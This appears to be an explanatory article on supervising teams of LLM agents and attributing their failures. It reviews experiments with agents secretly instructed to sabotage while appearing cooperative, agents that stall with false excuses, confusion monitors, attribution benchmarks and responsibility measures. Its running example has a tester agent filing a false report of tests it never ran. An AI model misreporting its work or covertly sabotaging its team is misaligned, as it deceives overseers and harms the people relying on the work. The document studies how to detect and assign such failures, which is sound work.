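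In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) put a faulty agent into a working team. Four GPT-5.4 mini agents made onion-and-tomato soup in a version of the cooperative video game Overcooked. Player 1 fetched onions, Player 2 fetched tomatoes, Player 3 sliced them, and Player 4 cooked and served. Each episode lasted 180 seconds, and the agents could chat while they worked.

In the faulty conditions, Player 2 had hidden instructions to misbehave in one of three ways, which it did in roughly 30% of the relevant steps while remaining cooperative in chat. The "Reneger" agreed to a job and then did something else, usually another player's job. The "Misallocator" did its own job but kept taking over other players' work. The "Disruptor" did its own job but left ingredients on random tables, so its teammates had to fetch them.

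The researchers combined three kitchen layouts, four conditions (the three faults and a fault-free team) and two versions of the prompt for Player 2's teammates. They ran each combination 30 times, which makes 720 episodes. The table covers the milder prompt, with 90 episodes for each condition:

| | Fault-free | Reneger | Misallocator | Disruptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average soups served | 7.4 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
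| Average action at which a teammate first reported trouble | – | 47 | 42 | 77 |
| Episodes in which a message named Player 2 | – | 90% | 88% | 97% |
| ...and described the problem | – | 61% | 54% | 31% |
| ...and said what to do about it | – | 12% | 20% | 13% |

It is hard to tell whether the high naming rates reflect successful detection, because the prompt told agents to address a specific player by name whenever they raised a problem. They would probably have named Player 2 in many fault-free episodes as well, but Heo and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

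The rates at which teammates named Player 2 and described the problem in the same message are more informative. The Reneger was easiest to diagnose, because its teammates could compare what it had just promised with what was on the board. One of them wrote, "Player 2, the right pot only has tomatoes." With the Misallocator, the other players at first adjusted their own roles and blamed one another. Player 2 looked busy and, when challenged, claimed to be helping.

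The Disruptor did the most damage. Its teammates saw that tomato slices were missing, but the cause was an ingredient left on the wrong table several steps earlier. In 64 of the 90 episodes, the teammates repeated the same request at least once without adding new information.

No message could change Player 2's behaviour, so the team could recover only if the other players reorganised their work. With the Reneger, 48% of the corrections came from players deciding to do the job themselves, and the rate of serving soup clearly improved after detection. It improved less with the Misallocator and hardly at all with the Disruptor.

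Heo and colleagues conclude that a team recovers when one message gives both the name and the diagnosis. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of three faults that also differ in how easy they are to work around. A team that has found a workaround may be better able to describe the problem.

A supervisor with a ledger has an advantage over these cooks because it can catch a Misallocator by comparing the agent that took each action with the agent that holds the duty. If the log shows that the tester edited the patch, the tester has acted outside its role, however helpful its explanation sounds. The same comparison reveals an agent that has abandoned its role, because its log entries stop matching its row in the ledger. Catching a Disruptor requires measurements over time, such as how long each patch takes to get from the coder to the releaser.

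### Uncertainty as an early warning

The supervisor may be able to intervene before an agent does any damage. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) introduces a monitor that looks for signs of confusion. A "rogue" agent in this paper is one that causes its team to fail, whether or not it intends harm.

The main test of the monitor was a detective game. In one version, one agent knows what the culprit looks like, another knows what all the suspects look like, and they have to identify the culprit by exchanging messages. A wrong accusation loses the game.

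The monitor's main signal is the spread of the model's probabilities when it names a suspect. One measure of this is entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the probability the model gives to option i. The entropy is about 0.2 for an agent that is 97% sure of one suspect and gives the other 3% to a second, and about 3.3 for an agent that considers ten suspects equally likely. A simple classifier trained on earlier games estimates the team's chance of winning from signals like this and the number of turns taken. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system wipes the conversation and the agents start again.

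With one restart allowed, the win rate in this version rose by 6 percentage points for GPT-4o and by about 10 for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The gains were smaller, at 4 to 7 points, in a version where all agents had the same abilities. In a fishing simulation where agents must avoid exhausting a shared stock, the stock survived in 55% of runs with Qwen1.5, up from 35%. But that test had only 20 starting conditions, and the margins of error were about plus or minus 20 points.

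Qwen2.5 won 70% of its games when the system restarted the whole conversation after an alarm, compared with 60% with no intervention and 57% when the system reset only the step of the agent that had triggered the alarm. The single-step reset probably did worse because the bad information was already in the shared conversation. If the supervisor replaces a confused tester, it should therefore also remove the tester's unverified claims from what the reviewer reads.

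The researchers examined 50 alarms by hand. In 48% of them an agent had shared false information, in 16% it kept asking about the same suspect, in 8% it had lost track of its role, and in 4% it had forgotten something it had been told. They identified no problem in the remaining 24%.

This monitor suits confused agents but would probably miss lazy ones, because a reviewer that always writes "no concerns" may assign a very high probability to its next word. The method also needs examples of past successes and failures and access to the model's probabilities. A restart cannot undo a patch that customers have already installed.

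### Prompt replies that stall the team

An agent can also hold up its team by replying promptly with excuses. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this with agents that schedule meetings for different people. In the main test, a professor's agent had to find a time that suited several teaching assistants, each with their own agent and private calendar. The researchers ran each set-up ten times.

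Agents often failed even when none of them was a saboteur. When all the agents ran on GPT-5.4 and held a separate conversation with each partner, they booked the meeting in 50% of runs with one assistant and 20% with seven. In a simpler test with one student and one professor, the agents exchanged about 160 messages on average, mostly because they kept thanking each other and confirming what they had already agreed.

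A team with Claude Opus 4.8 as the professor's agent and seven assistants never succeeded when the conversations were separate, but succeeded in 90% of runs once the professor's agent could see all of them together. A supervisor that blamed the agents for the earlier failures would have missed their cause, the separate conversations.

Chugh and colleagues then replaced one honest assistant's agent with one that always answered quickly and gave a reason its owner couldn't come. In a group chat with three assistants, the share of runs that booked a meeting fell from 90% to 0% for the GPT-5.4 team and from 90% to 30% for the mixed team. Some professors' agents booked a time and then cancelled it when the faulty agent objected. Others waited for the professor to decide.

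The staller succeeded largely because the task did not specify how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting. The researchers propose that agents agree on such rules in advance, as part of a "social harness", a layer of software that governs how agents deal with each other. The harness would also verify identities, keep messages in order, screen out invalid ones and store records for later investigation. The researchers have not yet built and tested the full design.

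When agents work for different people, there may be nobody who can check whether an agent's excuse is true. A supervisor whose agents all work for one company usually can check. For example, if the tester says the test server is down, the supervisor can look at the server. Listing a backup tester in the ledger also limits the damage, whatever the excuse.

### When vigilance costs more than it saves

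If agents are slow to diagnose a faulty teammate, it is tempting to make them more suspicious. Heo and colleagues tried this in half of their episodes. The stronger prompt told agents to name the player responsible, describe the problem and give one instruction to fix it. They report these averages:

| Condition | Soups with the milder prompt | Soups with the stronger prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-free | 8.0 | 5.0 |
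| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The stronger prompt helped against the Misallocator and the Disruptor but cut the output of fault-free teams by 37.5%. Agents mistook ordinary delays for misconduct. Each accusation interrupted both the player who wrote it and the player who had to respond, although the delay would often have resolved itself.

The loss of output in fault-free teams is better established than the gains against faults, because some of the paper's figures for the milder prompt conflict. Elsewhere the paper reports 7.4 soups for fault-free teams, 6.3 with the Misallocator and 4.7 with the Disruptor. By these figures, fault-free teams still lose about a third of their output, but the gains against the two faults almost disappear.

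Even the more favourable figures justify the stronger prompt only if faults are common. It gains 2.1 soups when there is a Disruptor and loses 3.0 when there is no fault. If p is the share of episodes with a Disruptor and the rest are fault-free, the prompt pays off when

2.1p > 3.0(1 − p)

which means that p must exceed 59%. With the less favourable figures, it must exceed 96%. No company would keep running a team that was faulty that often.

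Monitoring by the supervisor can also slow a team down. In the detective game, allowing one restart made games about 1.6 times as long in the version with two different agents. But restarting a game that has already gone wrong does little harm, whereas vigilance hurt the suspicious cooks in every episode. The kitchen's three-minute limit is also extreme, and a team with an hour to spare would lose less from an unnecessary question.

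The supervisor can monitor workers without messaging them by reading the log, comparing it with the ledger and counting finished tests. It should interrupt a worker only when it has specific evidence of a problem, and then put everything the worker needs into one message. At 13:40, for example, it could write to the tester: "The server shows no test run on this patch, and the suite takes twenty minutes. Start it now, or tell me what is stopping you."

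## Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Suppose nobody sends the tester that message, and the faulty patch reaches customers. The company now has a failed run, a complete action record and three agents that each made a mistake. Failure attribution means using the record of a failed run to identify the agent and step that caused the failure. Engineers use this to decide which part of the system to repair.

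When a run contains several mistakes, the agent and step blamed for the failure depend on the rule for choosing among those mistakes. Two published rules give different results for the untested patch, and neither identifies both agents that neglected a duty.

### The earliest decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. They treat a run τ as a sequence of steps, with one agent acting at each step. Z(τ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. To test agent i's mistake at step t, they imagine a second run, τ′, that is identical up to that step but has a correct action there:

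Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and 0 otherwise

A mistake is decisive if Δ = 1. If a run contains several decisive errors, the researchers choose the earliest:

(i*, t*) = the pair with Δ(i, t) = 1 and the smallest t

For the untested patch, let success mean that no faulty patch reaches customers. The result for the tester depends on what the later agents do in the imagined run:

| Mistake | Correction | Result if later agents act correctly | Result if later agents act as before |
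|---|---|---|---|
| The coder delivers a faulty patch | Deliver a working patch | Success | Success |
| The tester files a false report | Run the suite and report the failed test | Success | Failure: the reviewer approves without reading |
| The reviewer approves without opening the report | Open the report and refuse approval | Success | Success |

Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions are correct too, which makes all three mistakes decisive. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the rest of the run unfold from the corrected step. In that version, the tester's mistake is not decisive if the reviewer would have approved the patch anyway. The coder's mistake is the first decisive one in both versions, so the rule selects the coder.

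This is useful to an engineer who wants better patches, but it doesn't help find neglect. The coder wrote a patch as instructed and neglected no duty, while the rule doesn't identify the two agents that did.

The formula also handles omissions badly, because it replaces the action at a particular step, and a skipped test run has no step in the record. It can identify the tester's omission only through the false report at 13:50. If the tester had stayed silent, there would have been no action to replace. An investigator could work around this by adding an entry to the record whenever a deadline passes, so that "no test run by 14:00" becomes a step.

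### The last missed chance to recover

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for TraceElephant, their collection of failed runs for testing attribution methods. They select the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t ends in failure }

A mistake does not make failure inevitable if a later agent has the job of catching it. In one example, an agent makes up a fact, and two steps later a verifier that should detect such errors misses it. The rule selects the verifier's step.

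In the untested patch example, the team could still recover after the coder's mistake, because the tester had to run the suite. It could also recover after the false report, because the reviewer had to open the report and would have seen that it contained no test output. After the approval, no agent had to check the patch again, so the rule selects the reviewer. If the company had also told the supervisor to check every approval before release, the rule would select the supervisor.

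Getting this answer from the formula requires deciding which continuations count as feasible. Under a literal reading, failure was not inevitable even after the approval, because the releaser might have refused to publish. Chen and colleagues decide what is feasible by considering each agent's role, which in practice requires something like an obligation ledger.

This rule is more likely to find neglect, because it can select an agent for failing to make a check. But it selects only one agent, so it leaves out the tester. It also makes no allowance for excuses. If the tester had attached a convincing forged log and the reviewer had studied every line, the rule would still select the reviewer for missing the last chance, although the reviewer had done its duty.

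A supervisor should therefore use the ledger and the log to establish who neglected a duty, and use attribution to decide what to repair. Both rules are useful for repairs because the company needs a coder that makes fewer mistakes and a review that an agent cannot skip.

### Who&When, the first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could find the earliest decisive error. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. A program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team for each of 126 runs, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, Microsoft's agent team with two ledgers. The agents had to answer questions by searching the web, reading files or using other tools.

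Three experts labelled each run with the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. This took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per run. To judge a web search, for example, an expert had to visit the same pages and work out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The experts were unsure of 15–30% of their own labels and discussed these until they all agreed.

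The researchers then gave the records to language models in three ways:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole record and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the record contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left. A record of 64 steps takes six decisions.

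The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of runs, and the best method for identifying the step was right in 14.2%. On the Magentic-One runs, no method found the right step more than 8.77% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

These figures come from older models, but newer models have not solved the problem. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) repeated the three methods with GPT-5. The best step accuracy was 31.8% on the CaptainAgent runs and 13.8% on the Magentic-One runs. The Magentic-One records are much longer, averaging 51.6 steps compared with 8.7 for CaptainAgent.

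### What a fuller record adds

Who&When includes each agent's output, but not the instructions and messages the agent received. If a reviewer's record shows only "Approved", an engineer cannot tell whether the reviewer received the test report. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures could not be reliably attributed by developers using such records.

TraceElephant includes the inputs. Chen and colleagues collected 380 runs, of which 220 failed: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single coding agent, and the benchmark treats its planning, coordination and tool-use parts as separate components, so a fifth of the failures do not come from a team of agents in the usual sense.

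Each record also has metadata, such as the agents' configurations and the design of the system. The main attribution method was an agent, running on GPT-4o by default. It could browse all the outputs, open the input and output of any step, and submit a verdict. It also had the correct answer to the original task or, for coding tasks, the pass or fail result of the tests.

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
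|---|---|---|
| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Record without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Record without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Record without either | 54% | 17% |
| Full record, with re-running | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Chen and colleagues report that full records improve accuracy "by up to 76%". This is the relative gain in identifying the step, where accuracy rises from 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points. Even with the full record, the method names the wrong step in about 70% of runs. Accuracy in identifying the agent rises by 12 points, a relative gain of 22%.

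The comparison still gives a company a good reason to keep inputs as well as outputs. Leaving out only the inputs lowered step accuracy by 11 points, more than leaving out the metadata did.

A supervisor often won't know the correct result. Without it, the method's accuracy on full records fell to 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step.

Re-running added only three percentage points of step accuracy, or about seven more correct verdicts out of 220. The method first proposes up to three suspect steps. It then replays the run to each one, changes the input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and checks the next three steps. It stops there because Chen and colleagues found that correcting a step often failed to rescue the whole task. A successful re-run therefore shows that the correction improved the agent's behaviour for a few steps, but not that it would have made the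 task succeed.

Early mistakes are particularly hard to find. In the Magentic-One runs, the method found the decisive step 8% of the time when it was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Yet most of the decisive steps in these runs came early, often in the initial plan. A bad plan may look reasonable until the work that depends on it fails, and by then the record contains many errors that are more obvious.

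### Newer methods

The three original prompting methods leave most of the reasoning to the model that reads the record. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, groups the alternatives into data-driven, constraint-guided and causal-inference methods. Four recent examples show how much these alternatives differ in what they calculate and output.

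**Testing hypotheses.** *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of possible errors instead of suspected agents. Its input is the full record, the agents' names and a set of hypotheses such as "An agent deviated from the specified task requirements". A language model classifies each hypothesis as supported by the record, contradicted by it or undetermined. For each supported hypothesis, the model identifies the agent or agents responsible. The output is a list of agents paired with errors and does not identify a decisive step.

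A company could add the hypothesis "An agent reported a task as done without doing it". If the record includes the test server's log, the model should find support for this hypothesis and identify the tester. It could also identify the reviewer under a separate hypothesis about skipped checks. Because the method can identify more than one agent, it is better suited to detecting neglect than a method that must choose a single agent to blame.

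Its accuracy is low, though. Qiao and colleagues scored the agent–error pairs with F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best score was 12.2 on Aegis-Bench, a benchmark with 14 kinds of error, and 7.4 on Who&When. The method also sometimes made a model worse at identifying the agent. Qwen2.5-14B's agent score on Who&When, for example, fell from 49.9 to 36.0.

DCFA, a system by Wang and colleagues, takes the record and the correct answer to the task as input. A language model first lists everything that looks like a mistake. It then builds a dependency graph, drawing an arrow from one step to a later step only if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The model uses this graph to propose a decisive error.

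DCFA next examines the steps connected to the proposed one. A model writes a corrected version of the run and estimates how it would have ended if only the first i steps had been corrected. S(i) is the similarity between that estimated ending and the correct answer, so the gain from correcting step i is

ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i−1)

DCFA follows the arrows in both directions to the steps with the largest positive gains, and a model chooses one of them as the output. The gain calculation corrects the steps in order. For the untested patch, correcting the coder's step would be enough to produce a good release, so correcting the tester's and reviewer's steps afterwards would add nothing. Both would have a gain of zero, and their neglect would not show up in the calculation.

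The second stage raised DCFA's average step accuracy from 30.1% to 32.7%, but increased the running time per failure from about 32 seconds to 300. That is acceptable for an investigation after the event, but slow for a supervisor that is holding up a release.

**Following an error through the run.** Liao and colleagues' system, EMFA, is given the task and the record of the run, but not the correct answer. It finds the step where the failure became visible, then works backwards, tracing the information each step took from earlier ones. It then goes through these steps in order, using a language model to label each deviation as new, passed on, changed or corrected. EMFA separately searches for loops in which agents repeat an attempt without progress.

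Each search can contribute up to two suspects. For each suspect, the model judges whether a small repair would have prevented the failure. EMFA then outputs one agent and one step. With the untested patch, it would probably label the coder's fault as new, and label the false report and the approval as steps that passed the fault on. EMFA generally selects the earliest uncorrected mistake, so it would then select the coder.

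The search for loops matters because in some failures the team keeps repeating itself, and there is no single piece of bad information to trace. Without the search, step accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

**Modelling agents and steps together.** *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network on past failures. The network converts the task, each agent's role and the text of each step into lists of numbers. It combines each step with the steps before and after it, summarises each agent from that agent's own steps, and then uses the summary to reassess those steps. This helps because whether an action is suspicious can depend on which agent took it. For example, editing the patch is normal for the coder but not for the tester.

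ASCon outputs a probability of fault for each agent and for each step. It picks the most probable agent and the most probable step separately, so it could name the reviewer and a step that the tester took. A supervisor should treat such a mismatch as a reason to distrust the result.

ASCon was trained on data from the TracerTraj benchmark. On 790 test runs from the same benchmark, it identified the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%. On Who&When, without further training, its accuracy fell to 45.7% for agents and 20.1% for steps, so high accuracy on familiar systems is a poor guide to accuracy on a new team.

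ASCon worked much better as an aid to a larger model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone found the right agent in 58.7% of the Who&When runs and the right step in 22.3%. When Jiang and colleagues added ASCon's probabilities to its input, those figures rose to 67.4% and 43.5%.

### The best results so far

Liao and colleagues compare methods on Who&When when none of them has the correct answer. CHIEF in the table is an earlier method that also uses a graph:

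| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| All at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Binary search | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

On the short CaptainAgent runs, random guessing found the correct step more often than any of the three original methods. The newer methods are clearly better, but their ranking is less certain. EMFA found the correct step in two more of the 58 Magentic-One runs than CHIEF did, and in five or six more of the 126 CaptainAgent runs. The ranking is also uncertain because some of the other figures in Liao and colleagues' comparison come from earlier papers and some from their own tests.

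EMFA identifies the correct agent in about 69% of all 184 runs and the correct step in about 45%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon is correct on two or three fewer runs for each measure. The two systems use different language models, so such a small difference does not show which method is better.

DCFA does not belong in this ranking because it has access to the correct answer. Its best step accuracy was 53.2% on the CaptainAgent runs, with DeepSeek-R1, and 24.1% on the Magentic-One runs, with GPT-5. The TraceElephant figures do not belong either, because they come from different runs and use a different rule for attributing failures.

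Results from different papers may not be comparable, even on the same benchmark. On Aegis-Bench, ASCon reports an F1 of 31.8 for agent–error pairs, while VerifyMAS reports a best of 12.2. But GPT-4o-mini, a baseline in both papers, scores 9.9 in ASCon and 5.8 in VerifyMAS. The test conditions probably differed, so the gap between the two methods may be smaller than it looks.

### Failures with several culprits

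Who&When and TraceElephant each give one agent and one step as the correct answer for every failure, but this is a labelling convention, not a finding about how teams fail. Zhang and colleagues report that several agents made mistakes in many of their runs, and that a run may contain more than one decisive error. When it does, they label the earliest one, although the later ones are also decisive.

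In some runs, correcting a single mistake is not enough to prevent the failure. Wang and colleagues describe a Magentic-One team that had to find the missing character in a piece of code. The web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on without checking at step 9, and the assistant made up a solution at step 12. According to their analysis, correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped but not fully solved the problem. In such cases, they define the decisive error as the mistake whose correction brings the greatest improvement, which here was the one at step 12. This definition leaves out the web agent and the orchestrator, whose mistakes also contributed.

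Aegis-Bench allows several faulty agents in a run, and VerifyMAS can return several. A method that must name one agent cannot fully explain the untested patch, however accurate it is. None of these labels specifies how much responsibility each agent bears.

Disagreement among experts supports the same conclusion. In TraceElephant, before the annotators discussed their labels, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The annotators therefore agreed reasonably well, but far from unanimously. It is unclear how many runs these figures cover, because the paper describes dividing the runs among the three annotators for that first round.

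For both benchmarks, the experts then talked until everyone accepted one label. Discussion can correct an oversight, such as a missed message, but it can also hide a real difference of opinion. One expert might blame the coder for writing the fault while another blames the reviewer for letting it through, even though both read the record correctly.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as information and introduces a benchmark that preserves several perspectives on a failure. Earlier research mostly took this approach with socially subjective tasks, such as identifying hate speech. The paper describes itself as the first to study annotator disagreement in attributing the failures of multi-agent systems.

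Keeping every expert's label would make accuracy scores more meaningful. When two experts blame the coder for a failure and one blames the reviewer, naming the reviewer is defensible, but naming the releaser is an error. A benchmark with one label per run counts both answers as equally wrong.

### How accurate a verdict must be

A supervisor can act on some verdicts without human help, depending on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that the verdict is right, B the benefit of acting on a right verdict and C the cost of acting on a wrong one. Acting is worthwhile on average if pB > (1 − p)C, which means

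p > C / (B + C)

The following figures are invented, with costs and benefits in minutes of work:

| Action | Benefit if right | Cost if wrong | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the named step first | 25 | 2 | 7% |
| Pause the named agent while someone investigates | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Replace the agent and redo its recent work | 60 | 540 | 90% |

The best results on Who&When, about 69% accuracy for the agent and 45% for the step, are good enough for choosing where to look first and might justify a short pause. They are far too low to justify replacing an agent, because nearly one verdict in three would name the wrong one.

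The company should also estimate p for its own team by testing the method on its own past failures, labelled by people who know the system. A benchmark average can be far from the right value, as when ASCon fell from 81% to 46% on unfamiliar runs. Even if the method got every failure right, it would take 29 independent runs to be 95% confident that its accuracy was above 90%, since 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. At 27 minutes per run, labelling them would take one expert about 13 hours.

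The labels must also match the decision. If the company wants to replace agents that neglect their duties, it should measure how often the method identifies neglect. A method that always found the earliest decisive error would identify the coder every time this failure occurred, and the company would replace the coder while the tester kept skipping the test suite.

Another reason not to let the supervisor decide alone is that it may be investigating its own mistake. Orchestrators and planners were responsible for 18–29% of the failures in TraceElephant, depending on the system. Wang and colleagues recommend using their method to assist human analysis rather than replace it, especially when the stakes are high.

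For the untested patch, the supervisor could use any of these methods to list a few suspect steps. It could then check each one against the ledger, the test server's log and the file-access log, and send the company those records with its verdict. An engineer who receives only the name "coder" might change the coder's instructions and close the case without learning from the records that nobody ran the suite or opened the report.

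## Dividing responsibility among agents that acted together

Failure attribution usually identifies one agent, but both the tester and the reviewer neglected a duty before the faulty patch shipped. To divide responsibility between them, the company needs to measure how much each omission contributed to the failure. The available measures cover only causal responsibility, so the company still needs the ledger to establish who had a duty to act.

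### The but-for test

Under the simplest test of causation, the but-for test, an act or omission is a cause if the outcome would not have happened but for it. For the untested patch, the result depends on the company's release rule.

That afternoon, the releaser published whatever the reviewer approved. The reviewer's omission passes the test because the reviewer would have refused approval if it had read the report, but the tester's omission fails because the reviewer would not have read an honest report either.

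Now suppose that either agent could stop a release by objecting. Both omissions then pass the test, because one objection would have been enough.

Finally, suppose that a release stops only if both agents object. Neither omission now counts as a cause under the test, because the patch would still have shipped if only one agent had objected. Yet the agents could have stopped the release together. The test fails here because the causes are redundant, meaning that each omission was enough by itself to let the patch through.

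### Actual causation

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), deal with redundant causes by using a definition of actual causation, meaning the causes of one particular event. The definition, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, starts from a causal model. This is a list of variables with equations that show how they depend on one another. For the rule that both agents must object, the equation is

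S = 1 − T × R

T is 1 if the tester objects, R is 1 if the reviewer objects, and S is 1 if the patch ships. That afternoon neither the tester nor the reviewer objected (T = 0, R = 0), so the patch shipped (S = 1).

An omission is an actual cause if both it and the outcome happened, and the outcome depends on the omission under some contingency, meaning an imagined change to other variables. If the reviewer had objected, the equation would become S = 1 − T, and the release would depend entirely on the tester. The tester's omission is therefore an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is the reviewer's.

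Without a further condition, this definition would count too many events as causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's aim was perfect, so if Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on his throw. The definition therefore also requires that, if Suzy had not thrown, Billy's throw would break the bottle even when the steps between his throw and the bottle are held as they actually happened. Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle, and with that held fixed the bottle would not break, so his throw does not count as a cause.

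A similar case could arise with two reviewers if the releaser acts on the first approval it receives. If one careless approval arrives at 13:55 and another at 13:56, only the earlier one is an actual cause of the release. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, object to this kind of result. They compare it to two assassins who shoot the same person without knowing about each other, and argue that both are responsible whichever bullet arrives first. The two reviewers' neglect is also better judged this way, because approving a minute later does not make a reviewer more careful.

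The choice of variables also affects which agents count as causes. If any agent in the company could have stopped the release by objecting, every agent's silence was an actual cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of actual cause that takes account of what is normal or typical. A supervisor can similarly consider only the omissions of agents that had a duty to check the patch.

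### Degree of responsibility

Actual causation is a yes-or-no matter, so Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility:

degree = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the agent decisive. The degree is 0 if the agent's conduct was not a cause.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, no single voter could have changed the result. But for any given voter, if five of the others had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5 and that voter would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six majority voters is decisive and has a degree of 1, while the five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

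If either agent alone could have stopped the release of the untested patch by objecting, each agent's omission has a degree of responsibility of 1. If both had to object to stop it, each omission has a degree of 1/2, because one other change, an objection from the other agent, is needed to make it decisive.

Degrees of responsibility need not sum to one. They total 6 in the 6–5 election and 11/6 in the 11–0 election. This is reasonable because a degree measures how close one agent came to deciding the outcome, and several agents may each have been able to decide it. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) cites evidence that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility.

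Degree of responsibility is a poor measure of neglect, however. Suppose a company has eleven reviewers, a majority must object to stop a release, and all eleven approve without reading. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, but each has neglected its duty completely. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge a similar conflict with American tort law, where one wrongdoer's responsibility does not necessarily decrease because another also caused the injury. If Suzy and Billy break a $100 bottle together and Billy has no money, the owner may be able to recover the full $100 from Suzy.

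Degrees of responsibility are more useful for finding weak points in a team. Chockler and Halpern suggest that no component of a fault-tolerant system should have a high degree of responsibility for the outcome the system needs. Suppose the tester and reviewer both object to a faulty patch, and it is stopped. Each has a degree of 1/2 for stopping it if either objection was enough, since the patch would still have been stopped if one of them had missed the fault. If both objections were necessary, each has a degree of 1, and a single lapse would have let the patch through.

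### Degree of blame

An agent may cause harm that it had no reason to expect. Chockler and Halpern therefore define an agent's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility over the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was.

In one example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One has a live bullet and the rest have blanks, but none of them knows who has the live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

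Suppose that either agent can stop the release, and the reviewer believes that 20% of patches are faulty and that the tester skips 10% of its runs, independently of whether the patch is faulty. By approving without looking, the reviewer expects to let a faulty patch through only when both things go wrong:

0.2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.02

The reviewer's degree of blame is 0.02, even though its actual degree of responsibility is 1. The blame is this low partly because the reviewer neglected to open the report. If it had opened the report and seen no test output, it would have had good reason to think that nobody had tested the patch, and approving the patch would then have carried a degree of blame close to 0.2.

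Chockler and Halpern discuss the same problem using the example of a doctor who does not know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known and checked, and so should be judged by the beliefs a careful doctor would have had. A supervisor should use this standard too, since otherwise agents could reduce their blame by not reading things. This standard is also more practical, because a language model has no list of its beliefs to inspect, but the supervisor can look at what the agent received, what it had a duty to read, and how often similar work has failed.

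### The Shapley value

When a company wants to divide a fixed total, such as the cost of a failed release, it needs shares that sum to one. The Shapley value provides them. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides what a group achieves among its members.

Baier and colleagues apply it to responsibility. They first determine which groups of agents could have prevented the outcome by acting differently. They then imagine the agents joining a group one at a time. In each possible order, the agent whose arrival first makes prevention possible gets all the credit for that order. An agent's share is its average over all the orders:

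share(i) = (1/n!) Σ [g(P ∪ {i}) − g(P)]

Here n is the number of agents, P is the set of agents that come before agent i in an order, and the sum covers all n! orders. The function g is 1 for a group that could have prevented the outcome and 0 otherwise.

If either the tester or the reviewer alone could have stopped the release, the first to join gets the credit. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a share of 1/2. If both had to object, the second to join gets the credit, and each again has a share of 1/2.

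| Release rule | Tester's degree | Reviewer's degree | Tester's share | Reviewer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer decides | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Either can stop the release | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both must object | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The degrees show a difference between the last two rules that the shares do not, and the supervisor can use them to tell whether correcting one agent would have been enough. The tester's zeros under the first rule do not excuse it, because it had a duty to run the suite whether or not the reviewer would read the report.

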